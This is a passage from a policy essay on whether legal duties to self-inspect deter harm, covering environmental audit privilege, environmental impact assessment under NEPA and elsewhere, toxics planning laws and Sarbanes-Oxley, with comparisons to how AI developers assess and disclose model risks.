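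Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm, and the regulator would discover it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not. (The percentages are from Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, but the dollar amounts are invented.) For an informed firm to take the full harm into account, the expected fine must equal $10 million, so the regulator sets the fine at $33.3 million. If a repair costs $6 million, an informed firm would make it. But a firm that never investigates expects to pay only 15% of $33.3 million, or $5 million. Before counting the cost of the investigation, finding and repairing the fault would leave society $4 million better off but the firm $1 million worse off, so the firm prefers not to investigate.

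When a fault would cost more to repair than the harm it does, a firm that finds it would leave it alone, and the discovery would only raise the firm's chance of a fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that a negligence rule, which would impose no fine for leaving such faults unrepaired, removes this deterrent to inspecting. The rule doesn't help with the $6 million repair, where the firm still does better by not knowing about the fault.

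The regulator could in principle solve the problem by fining firms more if they have not investigated. If the fine were $66.7 million for a firm that had not investigated and $33.3 million for one that had, each would expect to pay $10 million, so avoiding an investigation would no longer save money on fines. But regulators rarely know how thoroughly a firm has investigated.

Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest using evidence that the firm investigated. If the regulator discovered a fault through an incriminating internal document, the firm had probably been investigating, so the fine should be lower. In their example, the fine without such a document is eight times the harm. They give the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but their calculations only work with four-thirds. They also propose an added penalty for any fault that the firm would have repaired if it had known about it. Criminal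 law usually does the opposite and punishes people more severely if they knew.

AI developers have much the same problem as the firm in this model, since they often can't tell what a system can do until someone tests it. A legal duty to inspect helps because the regulator can check that an inspection took place and punish a company that skipped it. But it's much harder to check how thorough the inspection was. A company that wanted a reassuring result could give the testers only two days, or an early version of the system, and still have a report to file.

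### Lawyers and careful wording

A company can also investigate thoroughly but try to keep the results from outsiders. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Companies therefore sometimes have their lawyers commission an investigation, hoping the findings will stay confidential if someone sues.

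*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers dominate companies' responses to cyberattacks, partly because they are supposed to be able to keep the findings confidential. The study used interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals. Lawyers also influenced routine risk assessments. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers said they had tried to prevent reports that flagged glaring vulnerabilities, for example with red labels.

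The lawyers are protecting their clients from a real danger. *Privilege Under Fire*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that an unprotected report on a breach can become a "roadmap for plaintiffs". But vague reports can also prevent a company from learning from its own inspections, because an engineer who joins a year later cannot repair a weakness that nobody wrote down.

Courts don't always accept the claim of privilege. In January 2021, in a case against the law firm Clark Hill, a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to protect a report on a cyberattack. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) explains that the court considered the report to have been produced in the ordinary course of business. Privacy World's *3 Ways To Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (2021) quotes the court as saying that, for many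 organisations, discovering how a breach occurred is "a necessary business function regardless of litigation or regulatory inquiries".

A company might have even more trouble claiming privilege for an inspection that the law requires, because it would have had to inspect whether or not anyone sued. It could respond by writing a vague report for the regulator and having its lawyers run a more thorough investigation separately. California's SB 53 gives developers another reason to be vague, because it penalises false statements about risk and vague statements are harder to prove false.

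### Privilege and lighter penalties

Since the 1990s, the United States has tried two ways to reduce the legal risk of honest self-inspection for companies under environmental law. An audit privilege prevents opponents from demanding a company's self-audit in a lawsuit or using it as evidence. A penalty reduction lowers the fine for a violation that the company discovers, reports and corrects. Some states go further and grant immunity, so the company pays no penalty.

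Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, 25 states had an audit privilege, and 20 of those also offered immunity, according to the EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce. The EPA opposed these laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

The EPA preferred its own Audit Policy of 1995, which offers lower fines without secrecy. It divides a fine into a part for the gravity of the offence and a part that takes back what the company gained by breaking the rules. Under the version revised in 2000, a company escapes the whole gravity part if it meets these conditions:

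- It found the violation through a systematic audit programme.
- It reported the violation within 21 days, without prompting from the government or a plaintiff.
- It corrected the violation within 60 days, took steps to prevent another and cooperated with the agency.
- The violation was not part of a repeated pattern and neither caused nor threatened serious harm.

If the company found the violation in some other way but met the remaining conditions, the reduction is 75%. The company may still have to pay back its gains from the violation, so the policy preserves some of the deterrent.

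Kaplow and Shavell provide the theoretical argument for lighter penalties for companies that confess. Suppose a company that has broken the rules faces a 30% chance of a $200 million fine. If the regulator offers to settle for a certain $60 million, the company loses nothing on average by confessing, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating. Breaking the rules still costs the same on average, so deterrence is unchanged. This works well when companies already know they have broken the rules. Guerrero and Innes (2008) point out in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* that a company that must first pay for an audit needs a bigger discount to make the audit worthwhile. The bigger discount makes breaking the rules cheaper.

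Privilege involves a similar trade-off. In the worked example, suppose a privilege leads the developer to replace its superficial inspection with a thorough one, raising the chance of finding the flaw from 30% to 60%. If the privilege also lowers the chance that the finding gets out from 50% to 10%, the expected loss drops from $30 million to $12 million. The managers learn more but have less to fear from building the risky design, and theory can't settle which effect is larger.

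### What happened to pollution

Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, tested this with data on toxic pollution from industries in different states between 1989 and 2003. They found that privilege tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. In the version in Guerrero's dissertation, privilege in civil and administrative cases cut toxic air pollution by about 35%, and immunity in those cases raised it by about 27%. Extending the privilege to criminal cases cancelled roughly two-thirds of the reduction. State laws modelled on the EPA's more limited policy had no consistent effect.

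The separate estimates for privilege and immunity are uncertain because they depend heavily on a few states. Of the 26 states that adopted either protection, only six adopted one without the other. Guerrero also interprets the immunity figure as the effect of adding immunity to privilege, not of immunity by itself. Still, the results suggest that a company's findings can be worth protecting even when complete forgiveness is a mistake. In a theoretical model by Angelucci and Han, the best policy is also to reduce an employer's penalty only partially when it reports wrongdoing by its staff.

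*Turning Themselves In*, by Short and Toffel, finds no evidence that privilege made companies more likely to report their own violations to the EPA, though it finds some evidence that immunity did. Companies were also more likely to report violations if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action. These findings are compatible with the fall in pollution, because companies with privilege may have audited more, repaired what they found and told nobody. The information effect would then explain the fall without deterrence.

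The violations that companies did report were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined about 3,400 of them from EPA cases between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy, compared with 17% of those the EPA found by its usual methods. In one batch of 600, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines the EPA would have charged before any discount were also lower for self-disclosed violations, so these were probably less serious as well as different in kind. The data can't show whether companies hid the worse violations, never looked for them or repaired them without reporting them.

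Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the study, however, found this improvement at facilities with clean records but no evidence of it at those with a history of problems.

For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as the auditors follow established best practices. They want to design it so that it leaves no gap in liability. A copy of the environmental privilege would be a poor fit for compulsory AI audits because, as Guerrero and Innes explain, the state laws do not protect information that also appears in reports required by law. A developer could not use such a privilege to withhold anything it had to put in a mandatory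 report.

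## Did environmental impact assessment deter harmful projects?

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a closer precedent than environmental self-auditing for inspecting an AI system before release, because it examines a project before it goes ahead, while a self-audit examines what a company has already done. EIA also has a much longer record. The United States introduced it in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, and by 2004 more than 100 countries were using it (Cashmore et al., 2004, *The interminable issue of effectiveness*). Researchers have found that EIA often changes the details of projects but seldom stops them. It has probably discouraged some sponsors from proposing harmful projects, but nobody knows how many.

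### From screening to monitoring

NEPA was a response to environmental damage by the federal government. In the 1960s, federal agencies were building dams, highways and power facilities, and nothing in their missions made them account for the harm to the environment. The act required every federal agency to produce "a detailed statement", called an environmental impact statement (EIS), on the likely effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment, and on the alternatives. NEPA also covers private projects that need a federal permit, grant or loan.

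The European Union's rules on environmental impact assessment date from a 1985 directive, on which Britain based its own. *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process* (1998), a study of forty British cases, divides the process into seven stages. The American process follows much the same order.

1. **Screening.** An official decides whether the project needs a full study. In the United States, most do not. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny put the number of federal decisions under NEPA at about 50,000 a year, of which only 1% involve an EIS. The others get a shorter review.
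2. **Scoping.** Specialists, other agencies and local people suggest which effects to study, such as noise from a new road or the loss of fish below a dam.
3. **Preparation.** The assessors predict those effects, compare alternatives and propose mitigation, meaning measures to avoid, reduce or make up for the damage.
4. **Review.** The authority checks whether the study is good enough and may ask for more information.
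5. **Consultation.** The public and other agencies comment on the study. In the United States they comment on a draft, and the agency then issues a final version.
6. **Decision.** The authority approves the project, refuses it or approves it with conditions.
7. **Monitoring.** Someone checks whether the sponsor carried out the mitigation and whether the predictions were right.

Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, report that the last stage of assessment, checking the effects of a finished project, was rarely carried out. They also found that many predictions were too vague to check.

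### Who writes the study, and who decides

In Britain, the applicant for planning permission is mainly responsible for producing the study (Estates Gazette). Developers often hire consultants to do the work. The local planning authority then considers the findings when it decides whether to approve the project (Thompson, Treweek and Thurling, 1997).

In the United States, the federal agency that proposes or approves a project is responsible for its environmental impact statement (EIS). An agency licensing a private pipeline is somewhat independent of the sponsor. But if the Army Corps of Engineers wants to build a dam, the Corps sponsors the project, writes the study and makes the decision.

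The Supreme Court has held that NEPA imposes only procedural duties, so an agency may publish a study that predicts serious damage and then go ahead with the project anyway. Many legal scholars have nonetheless read Section 101 of the act, which tells the government to "use all practicable means" to protect the environment, as limiting what agencies may approve.

When Ortolano and Shepherd wrote, an independent board in Ontario held public hearings on controversial projects, and its decision was final unless the provincial cabinet intervened. The Dutch EIA commission was also independent but could only give advice.

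### What EIA changed

Ortolano and Shepherd list benefits of environmental impact assessment drawn from an evaluation of the Dutch system. Sponsors withdrew unsound projects, chose better sites, rewrote their plans and rethought their goals, and sound projects gained legitimacy.

Projects are sometimes withdrawn after assessment. In Taiwan, the sponsors of a dam on the Liwu River used a scoring method that reduced the loss of a treasured landscape to a number. Opponents ridiculed the method. After a second, independent EIA and a new review of the economics, the government halted the project and made the area a national park.

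Environmental impact assessment (EIA) usually leads to mitigation rather than cancellation. A road gets a noise barrier, or the builder restores a wetland somewhere else. Ortolano and Shepherd attribute this to timing, because sponsors tend to commission the study after they have chosen the project and its location. Sponsors have little reason to pay for a study of a project that may never get funding, but by the time they commission one, they have already made the most important choices. For example, once an agency has decided to control floods with dams, an EIA of one dam will not cover the alternative of keeping houses off the floodplain.

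Cashmore and colleagues reviewed surveys that tried to measure EIA's influence. These surveys include British studies by Kobus and Lee and by Wood and Jones (*The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, 1997), a Dutch study by ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, and an international survey by Sadler.

| Survey | Evidence | Effect on project design |
|---|---|---|
| Kobus and Lee, UK | 22 environmental statements, 19 questionnaires | 47% had minor changes, 11% major changes |
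| Wood and Jones, UK | 40 planning decisions; documents and interviews | 68% changed |
| ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, Netherlands | 100 projects, over 600 telephone responses | 52% changed |
| Sadler, international | 324 questionnaires | 56% called EIA very or moderately influential on redesign; 48% said so of the choice of site |

Roughly half to two-thirds of projects changed in some way. Many of the changes were small, and Cashmore and colleagues describe the typical result as "fine tuning".

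EIA had even less effect on whether a project went ahead. Wood and Jones found that 35% of planning officers said it had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendations, but only one officer (3%) thought the decision would have been different without it. Another 47% thought it had made no difference, and the remaining 50% mentioned other benefits, such as information they could use to set conditions. In Sadler's survey, only 18% of respondents believed EIA always or often avoided irreversible changes.

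Even these modest figures may be too high, because they are mostly based on the opinions of people who work with EIA. Wood and Jones found that when officers said EIA had a real influence, their written reports did not show it.

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent numbers for NEPA. It uses documents from 108 EIS processes over 22 years to identify changes that agencies made and the reasons they gave. Public comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of cases. Agencies altered the project alternatives in 78 cases and credited the public in 69 of them. They altered mitigation plans in 45 cases and credited the public in all of them. They only occasionally switched to a new preferred alternative, though the summary of the study gives inconsistent figures for this, 11% and 21 cases out of 104.

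This is better evidence that EIA has an effect than a survey of practitioners, but it relies on agencies' explanations of their own decisions, and agencies have reasons to tell the public that they listened. The changes also don't always benefit the environment, since commenters can ask for a larger project. The sample includes only projects that had reached the EIS stage, so it excludes any that were dropped earlier.

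### The projects that nobody proposed

Ortolano and Shepherd mention another possible benefit, which they consider harder to document than the others. A sponsor may never propose a damaging project because it fears the project would not survive review. Such deterrence leaves no application, draft study or refusal for researchers to count.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of deterrence, because a low rate could mean either that EIA stops almost nothing or that sponsors have learned not to propose their most harmful projects. The Netherlands Commission for EIA collected answers from 14 jurisdictions. Six had rejected no projects, and the other eight had rejected between 1% and 20%.

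Counting refusals can be misleading. Suppose developers in two countries each have ideas for 20 harmful projects. In the first country, review is strict, so developers drop 15 of the ideas themselves, and the authority refuses four of the five they propose. In the second, review is lax, so developers propose all 20 and the authority refuses five. The lax country has more refusals, but 15 harmful projects go ahead there, compared with one in the strict country.

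Cashmore and colleagues believe that effective EIA systems deter unsound proposals, and that the surveys may therefore understate EIA's influence. Their evidence is thin. They cite the Netherlands Commission's survey and a work by Glasson that cites the same survey, so the two may not be independent. They also concede that the effect would be extremely difficult to quantify.

The closest observable evidence of deterrence is a change that a sponsor makes to its project before publishing its study. In Wood and Jones's cases, 31% of projects changed only before publication, 16% only after it, 21% at both stages and 32% not at all. (Cashmore and colleagues label the 21% "before or after", but this must mean both, because the other categories cover the other possibilities.) Just over half of the projects therefore changed before publication.

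Some of those sponsors were presumably trying to head off objections, but others may have learned something from the assessment. A developer whose consultants find a rare newt may move a road because it hadn't known the newt was there, even if it had no fear of the planning authority. The figures can't distinguish between the two motives.

Ruple and Capone used another measure for large oil and gas developments in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. They compared the damage expected under the first proposal with that expected under the final decision. This would catch improvements that a count of approvals misses, but it too covers only what happens after a project is proposed.

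To estimate how many projects EIA deterred, a researcher could compare what sponsors proposed before and after a country adopted it. The United States is a poor test case because Congress also passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972, so a fall in proposals for polluting projects after NEPA could have several causes.

### What makes sponsors take it seriously

Ortolano and Shepherd argue that sponsors build EIA into their planning when a "control mechanism" makes them do so. For example, a law may let an environmental agency, or citizens acting through the courts, block a project if the study is inadequate or if the sponsor could have reduced the damage.

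Without such a control, sponsors often avoid the study. Under Australia's national system, the minister who proposed a project also decided whether it needed an environmental impact statement. Between 1975 and 1985, ministers called for fewer than ten a year, or 4% of the proposals considered significant. In Rio de Janeiro, politicians pressed the state's environmental agency into exempting a highway between the airport and the city centre, partly so that the road would be ready for the United Nations' 1992 conference on environment and development.

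Controls can also fail because a project's sponsor is more powerful than its reviewer. In Kenya, development ministries resisted so strongly that the environmental unit could promote EIA only for private industrial projects unconnected to those ministries.

Where the pressure was strong, it changed how some organisations worked internally. During the 1970s, the Army Corps of Engineers set up environmental units in more than 35 offices and hired several hundred specialists. Many were hired to write EISs, but some learned to influence the engineers and used office politics to change or stop projects they thought harmful. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian power company, began in the late 1970s by adding EIA to finished plans. By the early 1990s, it had a vice-presidency for the environment and ran EIA alongside the rest of its planning.

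Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) explains how NEPA can deter harmful projects even though it sets no environmental standard. An agency's fish scientists probably care about fish, and they bring that concern into internal discussions. If environmental impact assessment has prevented many harmful projects, it may be because biologists talked engineers out of ideas before they became proposals. Assessment doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because the Corps and Hydro-Québec also faced strong public opposition to their projects.

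### Brazil's three licences

Brazil has some of the strongest EIA rules in Latin America on paper. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, explains that the firm behind a project usually writes the study, and an environmental agency reviews it and can refuse a licence. For large projects the agency is Ibama, the national environmental institute. A project needs three licences, for planning, construction and operation, and the agency often sets conditions that the firm must meet before getting the next licence.

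Brazil also has public prosecutors who follow EIA closely and can seek court injunctions to delay or stop a project. Ibama responded by publishing as much information as possible early on, hoping to hear objections before they became lawsuits. It also expanded from three or four permanent licensing analysts in 2003 to more than 400 a decade later.

These controls have not satisfied critics on either side. Consultations on the Belo Monte dam in the Amazon drew 4,417 participants, who asked 682 questions over 30 hours, but the final project still heavily affected indigenous and other forest peoples. Rebecca Abers studied six projects that were more routine and found that officials answered questions in technical language or dismissed them. She found little sign that local people had changed anything. Many activists want EIA to be used to decide whether a project should exist, while Ibama's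 staff see it as a way to improve a project that will probably go ahead.

Politicians and industry complained that licensing took too long. Between 2004 and 2015, legislators introduced at least fifteen versions of bills to change the process, and those that advanced furthest would have made it faster and less intrusive. One proposed constitutional amendment would have required the sponsor of a priority project to submit a study, but nobody would have had to analyse it, and nobody could have blocked the project.

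Hochstetler describes something close to deterrence in Brazil, where decades of resistance to hydroelectric dams forced planners to design new dams much more carefully than earlier ones. But the resistance began long before EIA had much force, so it is hard to say how much the impact studies contributed.

### Delay, length and broken promises

The most common complaint about NEPA is that it takes too long and produces documents nobody can read. In *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw NEPA, put the average environmental impact statement at over 600 pages, not counting appendices.

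Assessments are long partly because agencies write them to withstand lawsuits. An agency that expects to be sued has a reason to cover every topic a judge might ask about, even if it doesn't matter to the decision. In an opinion quoted by Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, Justice Brett Kavanaugh blamed intrusive court rulings for making "litigation-averse agencies" take ever more time.

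NEPA's defenders reply that the long studies are exceptional, since 99% of decisions get a shorter review. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from thirteen years and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions ended up in court. But that average includes many routine decisions, and the risk is much higher for a major pipeline or power plant. Ruple and Race also found that opponents were less likely to challenge an EIS that the agency had spent longer on. The extra time may have made the studies better or only easier to defend in court, but either way, a cautious agency would learn to take longer.

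Congress tried to limit the length of environmental impact statements in 2023. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2026) reports that statements for energy projects have become somewhat shorter since then, but 35% still exceed 300 pages. CATF did not examine whether the shorter statements were better or worse, or whether agencies had moved material into appendices.

A more serious problem for anyone hoping that EIA prevents harm is that often nobody checks whether mitigation, its main product, is carried out. Tinker et al. (2005) note that in England many people treat the mitigation measures in an environmental statement as non-binding proposals. Ortolano and Shepherd describe a study that called for double glazing in houses near a new road, but the road's builder had no authority to install it. In other cases, project sponsors ignored measures they could easily have carried out.

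One remedy is for the authority to turn the promises into conditions of its approval, and 72% of the practitioners in Sadler's survey thought EIA had a strong or moderate influence on such conditions. In New South Wales, Australia, the final EIS became a legal document, and citizens could sue a sponsor that broke its promises. Brazil issues licences in stages, which lets the agency check one set of conditions before it allows the next stage, but 77% of Brazilian practitioners in a 2017 survey thought implementation was poor.

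### The courts and Seven County

In the United States, the courts have been the main control on agencies. Under NEPA, a judge can set aside an approval and make the agency start again if the study was inadequate, but cannot reject a project for being harmful. The threat of such a ruling can change an agency's habits. The US Agency for International Development began to assess its foreign projects only after an environmental group sued it in 1975.

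On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court weakened this control in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, wrote a 3,600-page EIS and approved the line. The Board acknowledged in the EIS that the railway might lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not study those effects in detail. A federal appeals court in Washington set aside the approval for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision.

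All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, though three did not join the majority's reasoning. National Law Review's *A “Course Correction” for NEPA* (2025) sets out the majority's main points:

- Judges must give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail.
- An agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects, even if its own decision makes them more likely.
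- A flaw in the EIS does not necessarily mean that a court should set aside the approval.

Under this approach, a court asks whether the agency's choices were "reasonable and reasonably explained", as Mondaq's *One Year After Seven County* puts it.

The majority also wrote, as a criticism, that because of NEPA litigation, fewer projects reach the finish line and "fewer projects make it to the starting line". If the justices are right, NEPA stops projects before anyone proposes them, but it does so through cost and delay, which can discourage a solar farm as easily as an oil railway. This deterrence reduces harm only if harmful projects face more delay than harmless ones.

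Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* reports that agencies won outright in 71% of the year's federal appeals court decisions, and in 92% of those that came after the *Seven County* ruling. Only about a dozen decisions came after the ruling, and agencies already won most of the time before it. They have also won all 18 NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has heard.

Lazarus (2025) fears that the reasoning in *Seven County*, together with the Court's other recent rulings, could unravel American environmental law more broadly. The government has also loosened the rules itself. In 2025, 16 federal agencies changed their NEPA procedures at the same time, and Earthjustice complained that the public had 30 days to comment on several hundred pages of changes. If Ortolano and Shepherd are right about control mechanisms, agencies can now be expected to take their environmental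 studies less seriously. The effect on deterrence will be hard to measure, because there is no record of any harmful projects that NEPA used to deter.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Like the Army Corps of Engineers, an AI developer studies the effects of its own project and then decides whether to go ahead. But the Corps has to deal with outsiders at almost every step.

One of those steps is public comment. A federal agency publishes a draft EIS while it can still change the project, and Stava and colleagues' results suggest that agencies often do make changes. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice give the public at most a summary of a frontier developer's risk assessment and no chance to comment on a draft, so frontier models have no equivalent to the part of EIA best supported by recent evidence.

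Courts also have less scope to act on a poor AI audit. A citizen can ask a judge to set aside a federal approval because the environmental study was poor, but an AI developer in the United States needs no approval to release a model, so a judge has none to set aside. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn, which is closer to a control mechanism. A developer that expects the Commission to use this power has a reason to take its own review seriously.

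EIA is also designed around one main decision. This is awkward even for a dam, because engineers keep changing the design after the assessment, and it suits AI even less, because a developer trains a model, uses it internally, releases it, and then updates it or connects it to new tools. Brazil's three licences suggest a better arrangement, with separate reviews before a large training run, before wide internal use and before release. Unlike a dam builder, a developer can withdraw what it has built if the model runs on its own computers. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy.

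A dam also has a fixed site, and the people who live nearby know the river, have a strong reason to read the study, and can hire a biologist to dispute it. The people an AI model might harm may live anywhere, and most don't know they are at risk. However, a developer can test a finished model before releasing it, whereas engineers can't build a trial dam to measure its effect on fish. An AI review could therefore rest on better evidence than most EIAs, provided the testers have enough time and access.

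The biggest difference between AI development and projects subject to EIA is secrecy. Sponsors dislike EIA partly because it gives their opponents information, and American freedom-of-information laws let citizens obtain more. A company can use a powerful model internally for months without telling the public it exists, which would be impossible with an 88-mile railway. During this period, a review is likely to deter unsafe designs only if someone inside the company can hold up the project, or if staff gain the kind of influence that some of the Corps' environmental specialists had.

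Abandoned AI projects may be easier to study than abandoned dams, because a team that drops a design often leaves proposals, test results and messages about the reasons. Those records could show whether the prospect of a review influenced the decision, but the company owns them and has no general duty to give researchers access.

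## What happened when other industries had to inspect themselves?

Some laws, unlike those requiring environmental impact assessments, make companies examine their own work year after year. A few of these laws cover one group of companies but not a similar group, so researchers can compare the two. The best comparisons come from factories that handle toxic chemicals and from publicly traded companies. Researchers have no such comparison for aircraft certification, but the inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX recorded in unusual detail what happened to employees who had to approve their own company's product.

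### Factories that had to write a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses that term for laws that govern how a company plans, and compares them with two older kinds of rule. A technology standard requires a factory to install specific equipment, such as a chimney filter. A performance standard limits what comes out of the chimney and lets the factory decide how to meet the limit.

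Management-based regulation makes most sense where the older technology and performance standards both fail. A regulator can't write a good technology standard if companies differ widely or change their methods quickly, and it can't enforce a performance standard if it can't measure the harm cheaply. Food safety has both problems, because juice processors all work somewhat differently and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back.

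In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has the same two problems, since the systems vary enormously and their uses keep changing. Their example is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona at night in 2018. They suggest that if the law had required a regulator or outside auditor to comment on the company's safety plan, the reviewer might have asked for more testing in the dark.

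According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), the main weakness is that a regulator has trouble knowing whether a company has planned responsibly. Coglianese and Lazer add that the conditions that rule out the other kinds of rule also make it hard to say what good management is.

American food safety rules show how such a law works. They use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A company that makes cooked chicken, for example, would list what could go wrong at each stage and identify the points where it can control the danger, such as the oven. It would set a minimum oven temperature, decide how often to check the oven, and write down what staff must do if the temperature falls too low. The company chooses the limits, but it has to follow its plan and keep records for government inspectors.

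Other management-based laws demand less. Coglianese and Lazer compare HACCP with rules on chemical accidents and with the Toxics Use Reduction Act in Massachusetts.

| Programme | What the company plans for | Must it follow the plan? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP | Contamination of food | Yes | Government inspectors, who can see the plan and the records |
| Chemical accident rules | Fires, explosions and toxic leaks | Yes | The company, by an audit every three years; government inspectors, sometimes unannounced |
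| Massachusetts toxics law | Using fewer toxic chemicals | No | A planner authorised by the state certifies the plan, which the public cannot see |

Requiring a factory to write a plan can lead to improvements even if the factory is free to ignore the plan, because looking for improvements costs money that the factory might not otherwise spend. Suppose a study of a factory's solvents would cost $30,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a way to save $100,000. On average the study would save $20,000, which is less than it costs, so the factory doesn't commission it. If the law requires the study and it finds the saving, the factory will make the change without a further order. This works only for changes that pay for themselves. For other changes, Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator may also have to require companies to act on what they find. California's SB 53 partly does this,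 because it requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

### Poor plans and better results

Three years after HACCP rules began to apply to fish processors, most processors still had plans that violated them. The Food and Drug Administration visited each processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. In meat and poultry, where government inspectors were in the plants every day, the Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants closely and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. The inspectors on site could judge whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was adequate.

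Coglianese and Lazer report that salmonella nonetheless became about 10% to 60% less common in the meat the department sampled, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

Perhaps even a poor plan makes a company pay more attention to its ovens and knives. But the same reform also introduced salmonella limits, which the department tested for, so the tests may explain much of the improvement. These are also simple before-and-after comparisons, with no group of plants exempt from the rules, which makes it hard to tell how much the rules achieved. Massachusetts credited its planning law with at least part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states, without comparable laws, also did better than the national average.

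### States with and without planning laws

Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) asked whether chemical releases changed more at plants that had to plan than at plants that did not. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report the chemicals they release.

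Plants under pollution-planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical instead of treating the waste. The laws lowered releases to roughly 30% below what the other plants' record would have predicted. The effect lasted about six years, after which Bennear could no longer detect a difference.

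The effect may have faded because factories made the cheap improvements in their first few plans and then ran out of them. In that case the law worked, and the gains remain even if the gap with other states stops growing, or closes as those states catch up. Another possibility is that staff started copying the previous year's plan. AI developers change their systems so often that each new model should offer more cheap improvements, but a tired reviewer can copy last year's risk assessment as easily as factory staff can copy a plan.

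Because Bennear compared changes over time, the result doesn't depend on the planning states starting with cleaner factories. It could still mislead if factories in those states were already improving faster for other reasons. The plants also reported their own releases, and the releases were measured by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a potent poison.

Self-reporting is a concern when regulators can't easily check the reports. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* also compares states' pollution-prevention programmes, and it found that plants responded to filing fees and to penalties for not reporting only where regulators could easily monitor the chemical. For most regulators, a model's dangerous capabilities are more like the chemicals that are hard to monitor, so they would have difficulty checking an AI developer's account of them.

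Bennear's study remains the best of the little evidence that a duty to plan can reduce harm by itself. In a wider review, *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese conclude that flexible rules sometimes work to some degree, and that their results vary. The National Academies complain in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that claims for one type of regulation over another are too often anecdotal.

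### Promises that companies kept

A company may also promise to police itself without being very serious about it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities kept such promises. The facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and some had committed to self-policing under the EPA's Audit Policy, which lowers fines for self-reported violations. They compared how well facilities complied after committing, and under what conditions.

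Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, as a simple theory of deterrence would predict. A less obvious result is that they were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who commits to self-policing because a regulator has just threatened the plant may only want the regulator to go away. Frequent inspections don't have this drawback, because they apply to everyone and don't force anyone to make the promise.

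Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. This is a problem for a policy that relies on self-inspection, because the public most needs it to work at those facilities. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

The facilities chose whether to make the commitment, so the study is a better guide to voluntary pledges than to legal duties. The White House accord on AI is a voluntary pledge, and no government inspector is assigned to check whether the signatories keep it. Judging by Short and Toffel's evidence, companies that already take safety seriously would probably keep it anyway, while others would be more likely to let it lapse.

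### Company accounts, with and without an outside auditor

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies that had published false accounts. Section 404 deals with internal controls over financial reporting. These are routines that catch mistakes and fraud, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods can't also approve the payment.

Under Section 404(a), managers must assess the controls every year and say publicly whether they work. Under Section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also test the controls and give its own opinion, called an attestation. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a serious error in the accounts, the company has a "material weakness" and can't report that its controls are effective.

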